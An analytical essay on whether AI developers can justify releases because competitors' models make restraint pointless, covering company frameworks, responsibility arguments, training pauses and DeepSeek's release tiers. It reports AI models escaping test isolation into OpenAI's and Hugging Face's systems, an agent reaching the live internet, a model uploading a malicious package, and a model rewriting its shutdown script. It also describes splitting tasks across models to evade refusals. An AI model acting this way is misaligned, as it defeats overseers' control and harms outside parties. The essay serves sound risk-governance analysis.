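Anthropic now has to meet extra requirements when it relies on this argument. If it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but justifies going ahead partly because its share of that risk is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison is a major factor in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit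 Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Normally the chief executive and one other officer decide. These rules make it harder to use the argument casually, but the board could still approve a comparison that is wrong.

Anthropic also applies this reasoning in reverse. If it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

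Google DeepMind has moved partly in the other direction. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of safety measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones, and in September it removed that sentence. It kept the security provision shown in the table and a statement that some measures protect society only if all relevant developers use them. The page announcing the September version (Google DeepMind, 2025) also describes an April 2026 update, which introduced a new kind of capability level.

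Meta, Microsoft and Amazon used the comparison to measure danger in their frameworks of February 2025. Meta's wording has an odd consequence if taken literally. Suppose Meta and a competitor were both about to publish models that could cause the same catastrophe. Meta's model wouldn't count as critical, because the competitor's would be enough to cause the catastrophe. If the competitor used the same test, neither model would count as critical. Williams and colleagues consider it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

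Commitment 6 of the European Union's code of practice, which covers security, seems to let a developer take open models into account when deciding how well to protect its own. This makes some sense because a thief gains little by stealing weights if equally good ones are free to download. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code allows the same comparison for safety measures, such as refusals and filters.

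### Checking that the other system makes restraint pointless

A company that relies on the argument has to show that the competitor's model is as dangerous as the company believes, that its safeguards really are weaker, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues treat these as successive steps. None of the companies' frameworks explains how to do this.

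Developers have trouble measuring how dangerous even their own models are, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Judging a competitor's model is harder, because the competitor may have exaggerated the model's abilities or tested them in a way that isn't comparable. If Alder relied on Dogwood's advertising, it might remove safeguards that were still stopping criminals from getting something they couldn't get elsewhere.

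Safeguards are also hard to compare from outside. Dogwood might keep some of them secret so that attackers can't plan around them, or it might use different methods that work equally well. Alder could send harmful requests to Dogwood's hosted service and count the refusals, but it wouldn't see whether Dogwood investigated the accounts afterwards. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of evaluating even their own safeguards, and that competitive pressure could bias their judgment of other companies' safeguards.

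Both facts are much easier to establish when the competitor has published its weights, because no hidden monitoring protects the model and anyone can test it, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3. The replaceability argument is better supported when a company cites a model that anyone can already download than when it cites a competitor's hosted service, and it is weakest when the company cites a model that nobody has released yet. Measured lags can help estimate when such a model will arrive, but not what safeguards it will have.

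Even if Alder is right about Dogwood's model, removing Alder's safeguards would leave the risk of misuse unchanged only if criminals knew about Dogwood's model and could easily switch to it. Williams and colleagues consider both conditions questionable. Some criminals may use a famous model because they have heard of it, even if a less famous one would help them more, and some may lack the hardware or skill to run downloaded weights.

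Suppose that criminals who would account for 30% of the added harm don't know about Dogwood's model or can't get it to work. Hospitals would then suffer 4.7 shutdowns a year rather than five. If Alder removed its safeguards, those criminals could use its hosted service instead, and the number would rise to five. Alder would have added 0.3 shutdowns a year, or $15 million of damage, while believing it had added nothing.

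Criminals must also gain nothing from having both models, which Williams and colleagues think is unlikely. Suppose each model finds a usable flaw in 50% of hospital networks, but they succeed on the same network only 40% of the time. Each then finds flaws in a further 10% of networks where the other finds none:

**networks where at least one model finds a flaw = 40% + 10% + 10% = 60%**

Criminals with one model break into 5% of the networks they attack and cause five shutdowns a year. With both models, they would break into 6% and cause six. The second model to become freely available would add one shutdown a year, as many as the first did, even though the two models have identical scores.

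Models can be useful together even when their abilities differ. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in 2024 that someone can divide a harmful task between a strong model that refuses dangerous requests and a weaker one that doesn't. The strong model does the difficult parts that look innocent, and the weaker one does the rest. A company that only compares two models with each other will miss what someone could do with both.

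### Accidents and loss of control

A criminal who already has one suitable model may have little use for a second, which limits how much misuse another release can add. Accidents, however, happen to ordinary users who aren't looking for the most dangerous model, so the number of accidents depends on how many people use a badly protected one.

Suppose that, without certain safeguards, a chatbot gives medical advice that seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year. If Dogwood removes those safeguards from a chatbot with 10 million users, 100 people a year are seriously harmed. If Alder then removes them from a chatbot with 5 million other users, 50 more are harmed each year. Alder can't excuse this by saying that Dogwood did it first, because Alder's users weren't exposed to Dogwood's chatbot. The excuse would work only for users who would otherwise have left for Dogwood. Williams and colleagues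 give similar examples, including chatbots that worsen users' mental health or assist suicide attempts.

The risk that people lose control of an AI system can also grow with each additional system, just as the risk of a pandemic grew with each careless laboratory in the earlier example. One model's escape doesn't reduce the risk from another. Williams and colleagues warn that the combined danger from escaped systems could exceed the sum of their separate dangers, because they might amplify each other's harmful behavior or exchange code and strategies. That possibility is speculative, but the total risk can grow even if the systems never interact.

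The replaceability argument applies mainly to deliberate misuse. A company that cites a competitor's hacking model to justify weaker protection against hacking still has no reason to weaken its protection against accidents.

### How one developer can lower everyone's standard

Suppose five developers have safeguards that each stop 95% of dangerous requests, and Dogwood then releases a model whose safeguards stop only 50%. If the others promise only to be more protective than Dogwood, they can all drop to 51%. A later release with even weaker safeguards would let them drop again. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the less careful developer keeps its safeguards from becoming the weakest, but doesn't by itself prevent a large decline. Preventing that depends on its separate condition that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase, which is the hardest of its conditions to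 verify.

The decline could begin even if no developer was careless. If Alder wrongly concluded that Dogwood's safeguards were weak and lowered its own, a third company could correctly observe that Alder's safeguards were now weak and lower its own too. Each later decision would rest on better evidence than the first. A series of small reductions could have the same result more slowly, because each would be measured against a baseline that earlier ones had already lowered.

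Anthropic is reasonably concerned that careful developers will lose influence if they stop while others continue. But the developers with the weakest protections gain influence either way, because they determine how fast the field moves if careful developers pause, and their protections become the norm if careful developers copy them. Restraint can also benefit careful developers commercially. Williams and colleagues mention that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that a company that already has strong safeguards is better prepared for future regulation.

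A rule that binds every developer would remove much of the problem, because no company would lose business by following it. Anthropic recommends that third parties judge whether developers have made an adequate case for safety. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. Until such standards exist, a company that says it would be stricter if its competitors were can make that claim more credible by supporting rules that would require it to be stricter.

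### Responsibility for harm that would have happened anyway

Philosophers discussed this argument long before AI companies used it. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who disapproves of chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. The scientist reasons that someone else will take the job if they turn it down. Glover distinguishes this argument from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

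Glover's best-known example concerns the second excuse. A hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. Later the bandits begin to have moral qualms, so on the next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but all the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, even if nobody can perceive that share. This is a good reply to ten developers who each call their own increase in risk negligible, but a weaker one to the scientist, because refusing the job might not change the total harm.

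Glover doesn't think the scientist should refuse simply to avoid taking part in something wrong, since that could mean caring more about one's own virtue than about the people at risk. But refusing may encourage colleagues to refuse too, and accepting may make it easier to accept something worse later.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a case in which two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit thought it would be a mistake to conclude that neither did wrong, because an act that makes no difference on its own can still be wrong if it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm. On his view, the people who together cause a harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently.

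Suppose two companies, Alder and Dogwood, publish equally capable models on the same day, and hospital shutdowns rise from four a year to five. If only one company had held back, there would still have been five, but if both had, there would have been four. On Parfit's account, the two companies together caused the extra shutdown, so neither can excuse its own release by pointing to the other's.

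Under this account, a company that is only reacting to another's release is less to blame. Parfit imagines that one person gives a victim a fatal poison. A second person, who knows the victim is about to die painfully, then does something that saves another life but kills the victim at once. The second person would not have acted without the poisoning, so the poisoner alone could have prevented the death and alone is to blame. Similarly, if Alder published only because Dogwood already had, Dogwood could have prevented the extra shutdown just by not publishing. Alder can't use this defense if it had planned to publish all along. Dated records of its plans could help outsiders tell which was the case.

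Courts have faced similar cases. In *Kingston v. Chicago & North Western Railway* (1927), sparks from a locomotive started a fire that merged with another fire of unknown origin and destroyed the plaintiff's timber. Either fire alone would have destroyed the timber, but the Supreme Court of Wisconsin held the railroad liable for all the damage. The court reasoned that otherwise two wrongdoers could each escape liability by blaming the other. It suggested that it might have ruled differently if the second fire had started naturally.

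Williams and colleagues describe a miner who is exposed to asbestos in five mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each employer could argue that the miner would have become ill without its negligence, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable. The researchers add that a company that introduces a safeguard and later removes it would struggle to claim it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

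Courts sometimes consider what would have happened anyway. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed an electric wire and died from the shock. The Supreme Court of New Hampshire reasoned that if he would have fallen to his death anyway, the power company owed little or nothing for the loss of his future earnings. The boy was already falling when he touched the wire, and nobody else's wrongdoing had put him in danger. A developer that points to a competitor's release is closer to the railroad than to the power company. These cases don't settle whether the developer would be liable, because a court would first have to find that the release was negligent and decide how much a criminal's own choices matter.

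A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, can object that blaming people doesn't protect hospitals. If five shutdowns will happen whether or not Alder publishes, and publishing would help researchers, then holding back makes some people worse off and nobody better off. On this view, Parfit's principle may be useful for deciding whom to criticize, but it isn't a good reason for Alder to hold back.

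That reply is convincing when Alder's release truly changes nothing, but consequentialists also have to count the chance that it does. Shelly Kagan made a related point in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), about buying chicken from a shop that reorders only after selling a whole batch. Most purchases have no effect on how many chickens the shop orders, but an occasional one triggers an order for the entire batch, so the expected effect of each purchase isn't zero. If Alder is 90% sure that Dogwood will publish an equal model at the same time, there is a 10% chance that Alder's release would be the only one:

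**expected harm = 0.10 × 1 shutdown × $50 million = $5 million a year**

Publishing would have to bring at least $5 million a year in added benefits to be justified. If the harm were as large as a pandemic, even a 1% chance that nobody else would publish could make the expected harm greater than any plausible benefit. Alder should also account for its influence on Dogwood. If Alder's restraint gave Dogwood a reason to hold back too, the chance that publishing made a difference would be higher than 10%.

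The consequentialist calculation is the better guide to whether to release, because one developer's restraint does not protect hospitals if the other publishes anyway. Joint responsibility matters more for deciding who should compensate the victims. It also gives Alder and Dogwood a reason to negotiate before either publishes, since they can prevent the harm only if both hold back.

### When one developer disagrees with the rest

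The replaceability argument assumes that somebody else will release the system, and often somebody will, even if nearly everyone thinks releasing it would be a mistake. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

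The same thing can happen with AI models when any one developer can act alone. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that publication is safe. All five have to judge correctly to keep such a model from being public:

**chance that at least one publishes = 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%**

The most optimistic developer decides for everybody, even if none of the developers is reckless. The larger the group, the more likely its most optimistic member is badly wrong. The table compares this with a hypothetical rule that a majority must agree before anyone publishes.

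| Number of developers | Chance of a mistaken release if each decides alone | Chance if a majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 11 | 69% | 0.03% |

If Alder is one of the five developers, the chance that at least one of the other four will publish by mistake is about 34%. Alder would therefore be wrong to assume that its restraint is pointless, because there is about a 66% chance that nobody else will publish. If all five made that assumption and published, the chance of the model becoming public would rise from 41% to 100%.

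Suppose Alder thinks publication is safe and then learns that the other four think it is dangerous. If each developer judges correctly 90% of the time, whether the model is safe or dangerous, this pattern is far more likely with a dangerous model:

**(0.1 × 0.9⁴) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1⁴) = 729**

If Alder thought the two possibilities were equally likely before anyone tested the model, it should now be about 99.9% sure the model is dangerous. Its own test results may look as convincing as before, but four equally good assessors have reached the opposite conclusion.

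That near certainty depends on the four judgments being independent. If all four relied on the same flawed benchmark, they would amount to one judgment, and Alder's own assessment would balance it. Alder also can't assume that a competitor that keeps its weights private considers release dangerous, because many companies keep weights private to sell hosted access. Alder should find out why the others are holding back before it counts them as disagreeing.

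Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position be less willing to act alone than their own judgment suggests. They suggest discussing the evidence with the others, deferring to a vote or an institution, or demanding stronger evidence before acting. They don't recommend letting any one member block an action. If each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of misjudging whether a model is safe, requiring all five to agree to a release would block a safe model 41% of the time. A majority vote would block a safe model, or release a dangerous one, less than 1% of the time.

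The advice is different for a developer that is alone in thinking a model is dangerous. It can't stop the others by withholding its own weights, and it should seriously consider that it may be wrong. But it may have found a danger that the others never tested for. Sharing that evidence with them before anyone releases the weights could change their decisions. After the first release, withholding its own weights may protect very few people.

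## Judging the decision to build a system or run it in-house

So far, Alder has made its calculations after training its model. If Alder kept the model to itself, a release assessment would show no added risk. But Alder had earlier decided to train the model, and the right baseline for that decision is a world in which the model doesn't exist.

OpenAI already treats development as a source of risk. Once a model reaches the "Critical" threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Its Astra model reached that threshold in hacking. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Someone who stole such a model could do serious damage before the company released it, and so could the model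 itself if it escaped the company's control.

### How an unreleased model can add danger

Thieves might copy the weights, and the danger this adds depends on what they would otherwise have used. Suppose there is a 10% chance that criminals steal Alder's weights as soon as training ends, and that a competitor will publish an equal model six months later. The theft would matter only for those six months, so the risk of theft adds 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05, expected shutdowns.

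A model can also do harm while its developer is training or testing it. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI describes testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face's, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

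A decision to build a system or run it in-house should be compared with doing the same work more safely, or not doing it at all. Hugging Face would have avoided this breach if OpenAI had isolated its models better, and no competitor's model was about to cause the same breach instead. The developer therefore can't excuse itself by arguing that someone else would do it anyway. Skipping the test is rarely the best alternative, though, because the developer would then know less about what the model might do later.

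An in-house model can also help its developer build a stronger one sooner, so the assessor has to ask when the stronger model would have arrived without that help. Suppose Alder's staff use their model to finish a successor three months earlier, and Alder will publish the successor, causing one additional shutdown a year. Using the first model in-house then adds 0.25 shutdowns, even if nobody outside Alder ever uses that model.

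| Alder's choice | Shutdowns added by criminals using the model | Shutdowns added because the successor arrives sooner | Total compared with never training the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never train it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Train it and keep it in-house | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Train it and publish the weights | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

An assessor who compared only the last two rows would find that publishing adds 0.45 shutdowns but would miss the 0.30 that Alder adds in both cases.

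Some dangers are harder to express in shutdowns. If only one company has a powerful hacking model, it could use the model against competitors, or a government could demand access to it. The danger depends on who else would have a comparable system, and how soon. Three months without an equal gives a company much less power than three years would. Publishing the weights shortens that period, but it also gives criminals the model.

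Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in July 2026 that if a state has a powerful model, the model is a danger whether or not its weights are open. This is true of the danger from the state itself, which can use the model either way. For that danger, the decision to assess is whether to train the model. Publishing the weights adds a separate danger from everyone else who can then use them.

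Building a model can also push rivals to move faster, as Alder's published weights did in the earlier example. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and warned that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. If news of Alder's unreleased model leads Dogwood to double its research budget, some of the harm from Dogwood's faster progress belongs in Alder's estimate, unless Dogwood had already planned the increase.

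### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed its development in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*.

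A second pause followed within weeks. On September 20, an AI agent in a training run reached a public chatbot service, although OpenAI had meant it to work only with a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company stopped the run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. In its safety case, a structured argument that the risk was acceptable, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The company resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*.

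An eleven-day pause in training was a modest sacrifice to avoid relying on a barrier that OpenAI knew had a gap. OpenAI could restart training whenever it chose, but it might not have been able to undo what an agent did on the open internet.

On November 18, OpenAI described its new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research, it keeps models in isolated environments. Before and during in-house use, it tests their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) and monitors them closely. Once outsiders can use a model, OpenAI adds protections against misuse and misbehavior on a larger scale. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection. Its systems automatically stop a job if they detect that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds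 of giving the order.

Those 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order, so the control depends on someone noticing the problem in time. Containment also does little to reduce the other dangers of an in-house model. A perfectly isolated model could still help researchers build a stronger one, and rivals could still hear about it and speed up their own work.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make these arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

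### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic later delayed training too, though it said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30 that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to safety projects.

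Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

Forecasters make an estimate like this by simulating AI progress with and without the delay and comparing the dates on which AI reaches a chosen level of ability. Progress in the simulation depends on quantities such as computing power and how much AI systems speed up research. Nobody knows the right values for all of these, so the forecasters repeat the comparison with many combinations of values. The median is the middle result, with half the simulated postponements longer and half shorter.

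The postponement is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic is holding back one training run while its research continues. As a rough approximation:

**postponement of the capability = length of the delay × share of progress that stops**

If 5% of progress stopped for six weeks (42 days), the capability would arrive about two days late. If 7% stopped, it would arrive about three days late.

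The rest of the progress can come from training existing models further with reinforcement learning, testing ideas on smaller models, and using current models to help with the research. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. When the postponed run begins, it can use any better methods found in the meantime. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) calls this stock of unused improvements an "algorithmic overhang".

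OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, faced a similar problem when he proposed common limits based partly on how well models predict text after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that he acknowledged this measure would miss advances made outside pretraining. They still think the limits would help, though less than other ways of slowing development.

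Competition can reduce the effect of a delay further. Suppose Alder would reach a dangerous capability in 12 months and Dogwood two weeks later. If Alder stopped all its work for six weeks, the capability would appear only two weeks later, at Dogwood. If both companies stopped for six weeks, it would appear six weeks later.

Persuading others to slow down could therefore matter more than the delay itself. Gangwar reports that Anthropic wants other companies to follow its example, but we can't learn from a simulation of one postponed run whether they will.

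The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic achieves during the six weeks. If Alder used a delay to cut the chance of theft from 10% to 5%, the capability might arrive only two days later, but the expected harm from theft would fall by half. Better alignment could likewise make a model less likely to cause an accident without changing when it arrives. An assessor should therefore estimate the postponement and the improvement in safety separately. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement, but even doubling its estimate would give less than a week.

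It is also unclear when Anthropic would have started pretraining without the pause. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a forum post about the announcement, one commenter asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later training stages anyway. If so, the pause delayed nothing, although the security work could still be useful. Another commenter thought an employee would expose such a deception. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators who have employee-like access and may be able to check whether the pause caused a real delay.

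### Slowing the use of AI in research

Anthropic made another commitment that the AI Futures Project expects to have a larger effect. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

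The table compares forecasts for the different measures. The forecasts for waiting periods assume that developers apply them repeatedly.

| Measure | Source | Milestone | Postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
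| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model and limits a tool that speeds up research. But Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. The paper uses the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so its results don't independently confirm Lifland's.

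All these postponements are short compared with the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude would come before AI reached a critical level of ability. Even if all research stopped during each wait, the total delay would be 84 days.

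### The case for staying at the front

If slowing down alone achieves so little, a careful developer might do more good by staying ahead. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argued that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic has tried to show that a company can be careful and still succeed commercially.

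Amodei argues that Anthropic can make AI less dangerous overall than it would have been without the company. Anthropic can publish safety methods for others to adopt and give competitors a commercial reason to copy its practices. When people join Anthropic because of one of those practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people have done so. This could plausibly influence competitors, but the evidence comes from the head of the company that benefits from the argument.

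The argument holds only if others would reach the same capabilities almost as soon without Anthropic. The small gaps between American companies suggest they might, although those gaps also reflect years of competition with Anthropic. The company would also have to be substantially safer than whoever took its place, and willing to give up its lead when safety required it. The six-week delay is some evidence of that willingness, since it has a commercial cost, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would accept a year's delay.

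The commenter RogerDearnaley illustrated the argument under StanislavKrym's post. Suppose there is an 80% chance that things go well if the careful developer builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Quitting then looks like a bad bet. But staying in the race doesn't guarantee winning it. If the careful developer has an even chance of being first:

**chance of a good outcome if it stays = 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%**

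If the careful developer quits and the others behave as before, the chance of success is 60%. But with one fewer competitor, the others might take more time over safety. If that raises their chance of success above 70%, quitting is the better choice. The answer therefore depends on how much the careful developer speeds up the others, which nobody has measured.

Amodei acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety practices. He doesn't think the trade is worthwhile, because he considers Anthropic's standard of safety far too low. He also notes that a company can influence others from second place. Amodei agrees that this works to some extent, but less well than from the lead.

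Every developer that considers itself the most careful can make this argument. If five companies each stay at the front to keep the other four from leading, all five keep racing, even though at most one of them can be the most careful.

Another objection concerns who should decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic is winning it. He questions whether the AI industry should police itself. His objection would stand even if Anthropic were the safest company, because a private company would still be making decisions that affect everyone.

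The disagreement over China depends largely on how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a few extra months of safety work are enough, American developers could slow down and remain ahead. Lifland thinks making the risk very low will take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so will probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If that failed and China's government was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without falling behind. Amodei also wants cooperation with China, but thinks stopping or pausing development is neither feasible nor desirable. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI couldn't be built safely.

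These arguments support staying near the frontier more strongly than they support going as fast as possible. A developer with a six-month lead could spend part of that time on safety and still be ahead.

### Keeping the strongest models in-house

A developer that doubts it can release a model safely might keep it for internal use only. That would stop outsiders from misusing the model through the company's own services, but it wouldn't make the model safe. In an August statement that Constellation Research quotes, OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable.

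Someone could still steal the weights, or the company could lose control of the model during a test. The company could also gain an advantage that competitors and the public couldn't see. Outside defenders and researchers would have no access to the model.

One way to reduce these risks is to restrict internal use too. annawang proposes that a developer send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of a model's exact weights and then, for a fixed number of days, use that version only for safety testing. This period could start at 10 days and increase to 90. The developer could continue training during the wait, since a ban on training might discourage developers from submitting versions for testing and would add to the overhang.

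Alder could go further and never use its model to develop a successor. That would remove the 0.25 shutdowns it adds by speeding up the next model, leaving the 0.05 from possible theft. If Alder's staff then used the model only to find and report flaws in hospital software, the resulting repairs would have to prevent just one shutdown in 20 years to offset that one-time risk.

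## Reaching a decision that others can check

Alder can now estimate how much harm its model would add under each option. The company still has to turn those estimates into a decision, and hospitals and regulators will want to know whether the decision follows from the evidence. In 2026, two companies that publish weights described how they make this choice. DeepSeek set out a procedure for its future models, and Thinking Machines explained a release it had already made.

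### DeepSeek's three tiers

Under the policy DeepSeek posted on December 3, approval to host a model doesn't count as approval to publish its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Tests that Concordia AI had recently run for DeepSeek illustrate why. One of DeepSeek's models tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the company's filters on, and 40% of the time with them off, as they would be for anyone who downloaded the weights.

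DeepSeek assesses four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. According to its policy summary, evaluators should ask what the model can do in each area, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in the release channel would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. When a model's weights are published, its tendencies matter more for accidents than for misuse, because a criminal can train away its refusals.

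Evaluators then compare the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading hosted models, and assign it to a tier.

| Tier | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessments, including tests without filters |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | Also a red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
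| L3 | Equal to or above the leading hosted models | Also a written record showing a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

A red line is a fixed level of risk that must not be crossed, whereas the tiers depend entirely on what other developers have released.

DeepSeek assigns a tier in each risk area and doesn't use overall rankings, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains. This is sensible, because a model that is months behind on general tests can still lead in one dangerous skill. Reaching L3 in any one area triggers the strictest conditions.

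If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that they come from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It also reports that the committee may invite outside experts. DeepSeek keeps the staff who evaluate models independent of those who manage releases. This should help, but people who build and sell the models still sit on the committee that approves them, and DeepSeek doesn't have to include an outsider.

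### Whether the tiers let risk ratchet up

Comparing a model with others doesn't give a developer a point at which to stop. In the earlier example of ten releases that each added 10%, every developer passed the comparison while yearly shutdowns rose from four to more than ten. The problem is worse when equal models follow quickly. If they always followed within a week, a model that caused ten extra shutdowns a year would add only about 0.2 before the next one arrived. Its developer could call that negligible, and so could the developer of the next, more dangerous model.

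DeepSeek's tiers have the same weakness. Suppose a model would cause seven hospital shutdowns a year if criminals could use it freely. The table shows its tier at three dates, assuming that the best open-weight and hosted models each become more dangerous by two shutdowns a year.

| Date | Shutdowns a year with the best open-weight model | Shutdowns a year if the best hosted model were free to use | Tier of the model that causes seven |
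|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 4 | 6 | L3 |
| In one year | 6 | 8 | L2 |
| In two years | 8 | 10 | L1 |

The model is equally dangerous at all three dates, but the conditions for publishing it become looser each year.

The red-line analysis could stop this. If DeepSeek set a red line at eight shutdowns a year and measured accurately, it would refuse to publish an L2 or L3 model that caused nine, however many similar models were available on other companies' servers. But DeepSeek requires the analysis only for L2 and L3 models. If a careless competitor published a model that caused ten shutdowns a year, DeepSeek's model would fall to L1 and no longer need the analysis.

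DeepSeek has other protections against a gradual rise in risk. Its evaluators must record a model's contribution to cumulative risk as well as its marginal contribution, and the company says it won't release any model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. L1 models also have to pass the applicable safety assessments (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). Those assessments might catch a model above the red line, but nobody is specifically required to look for one.

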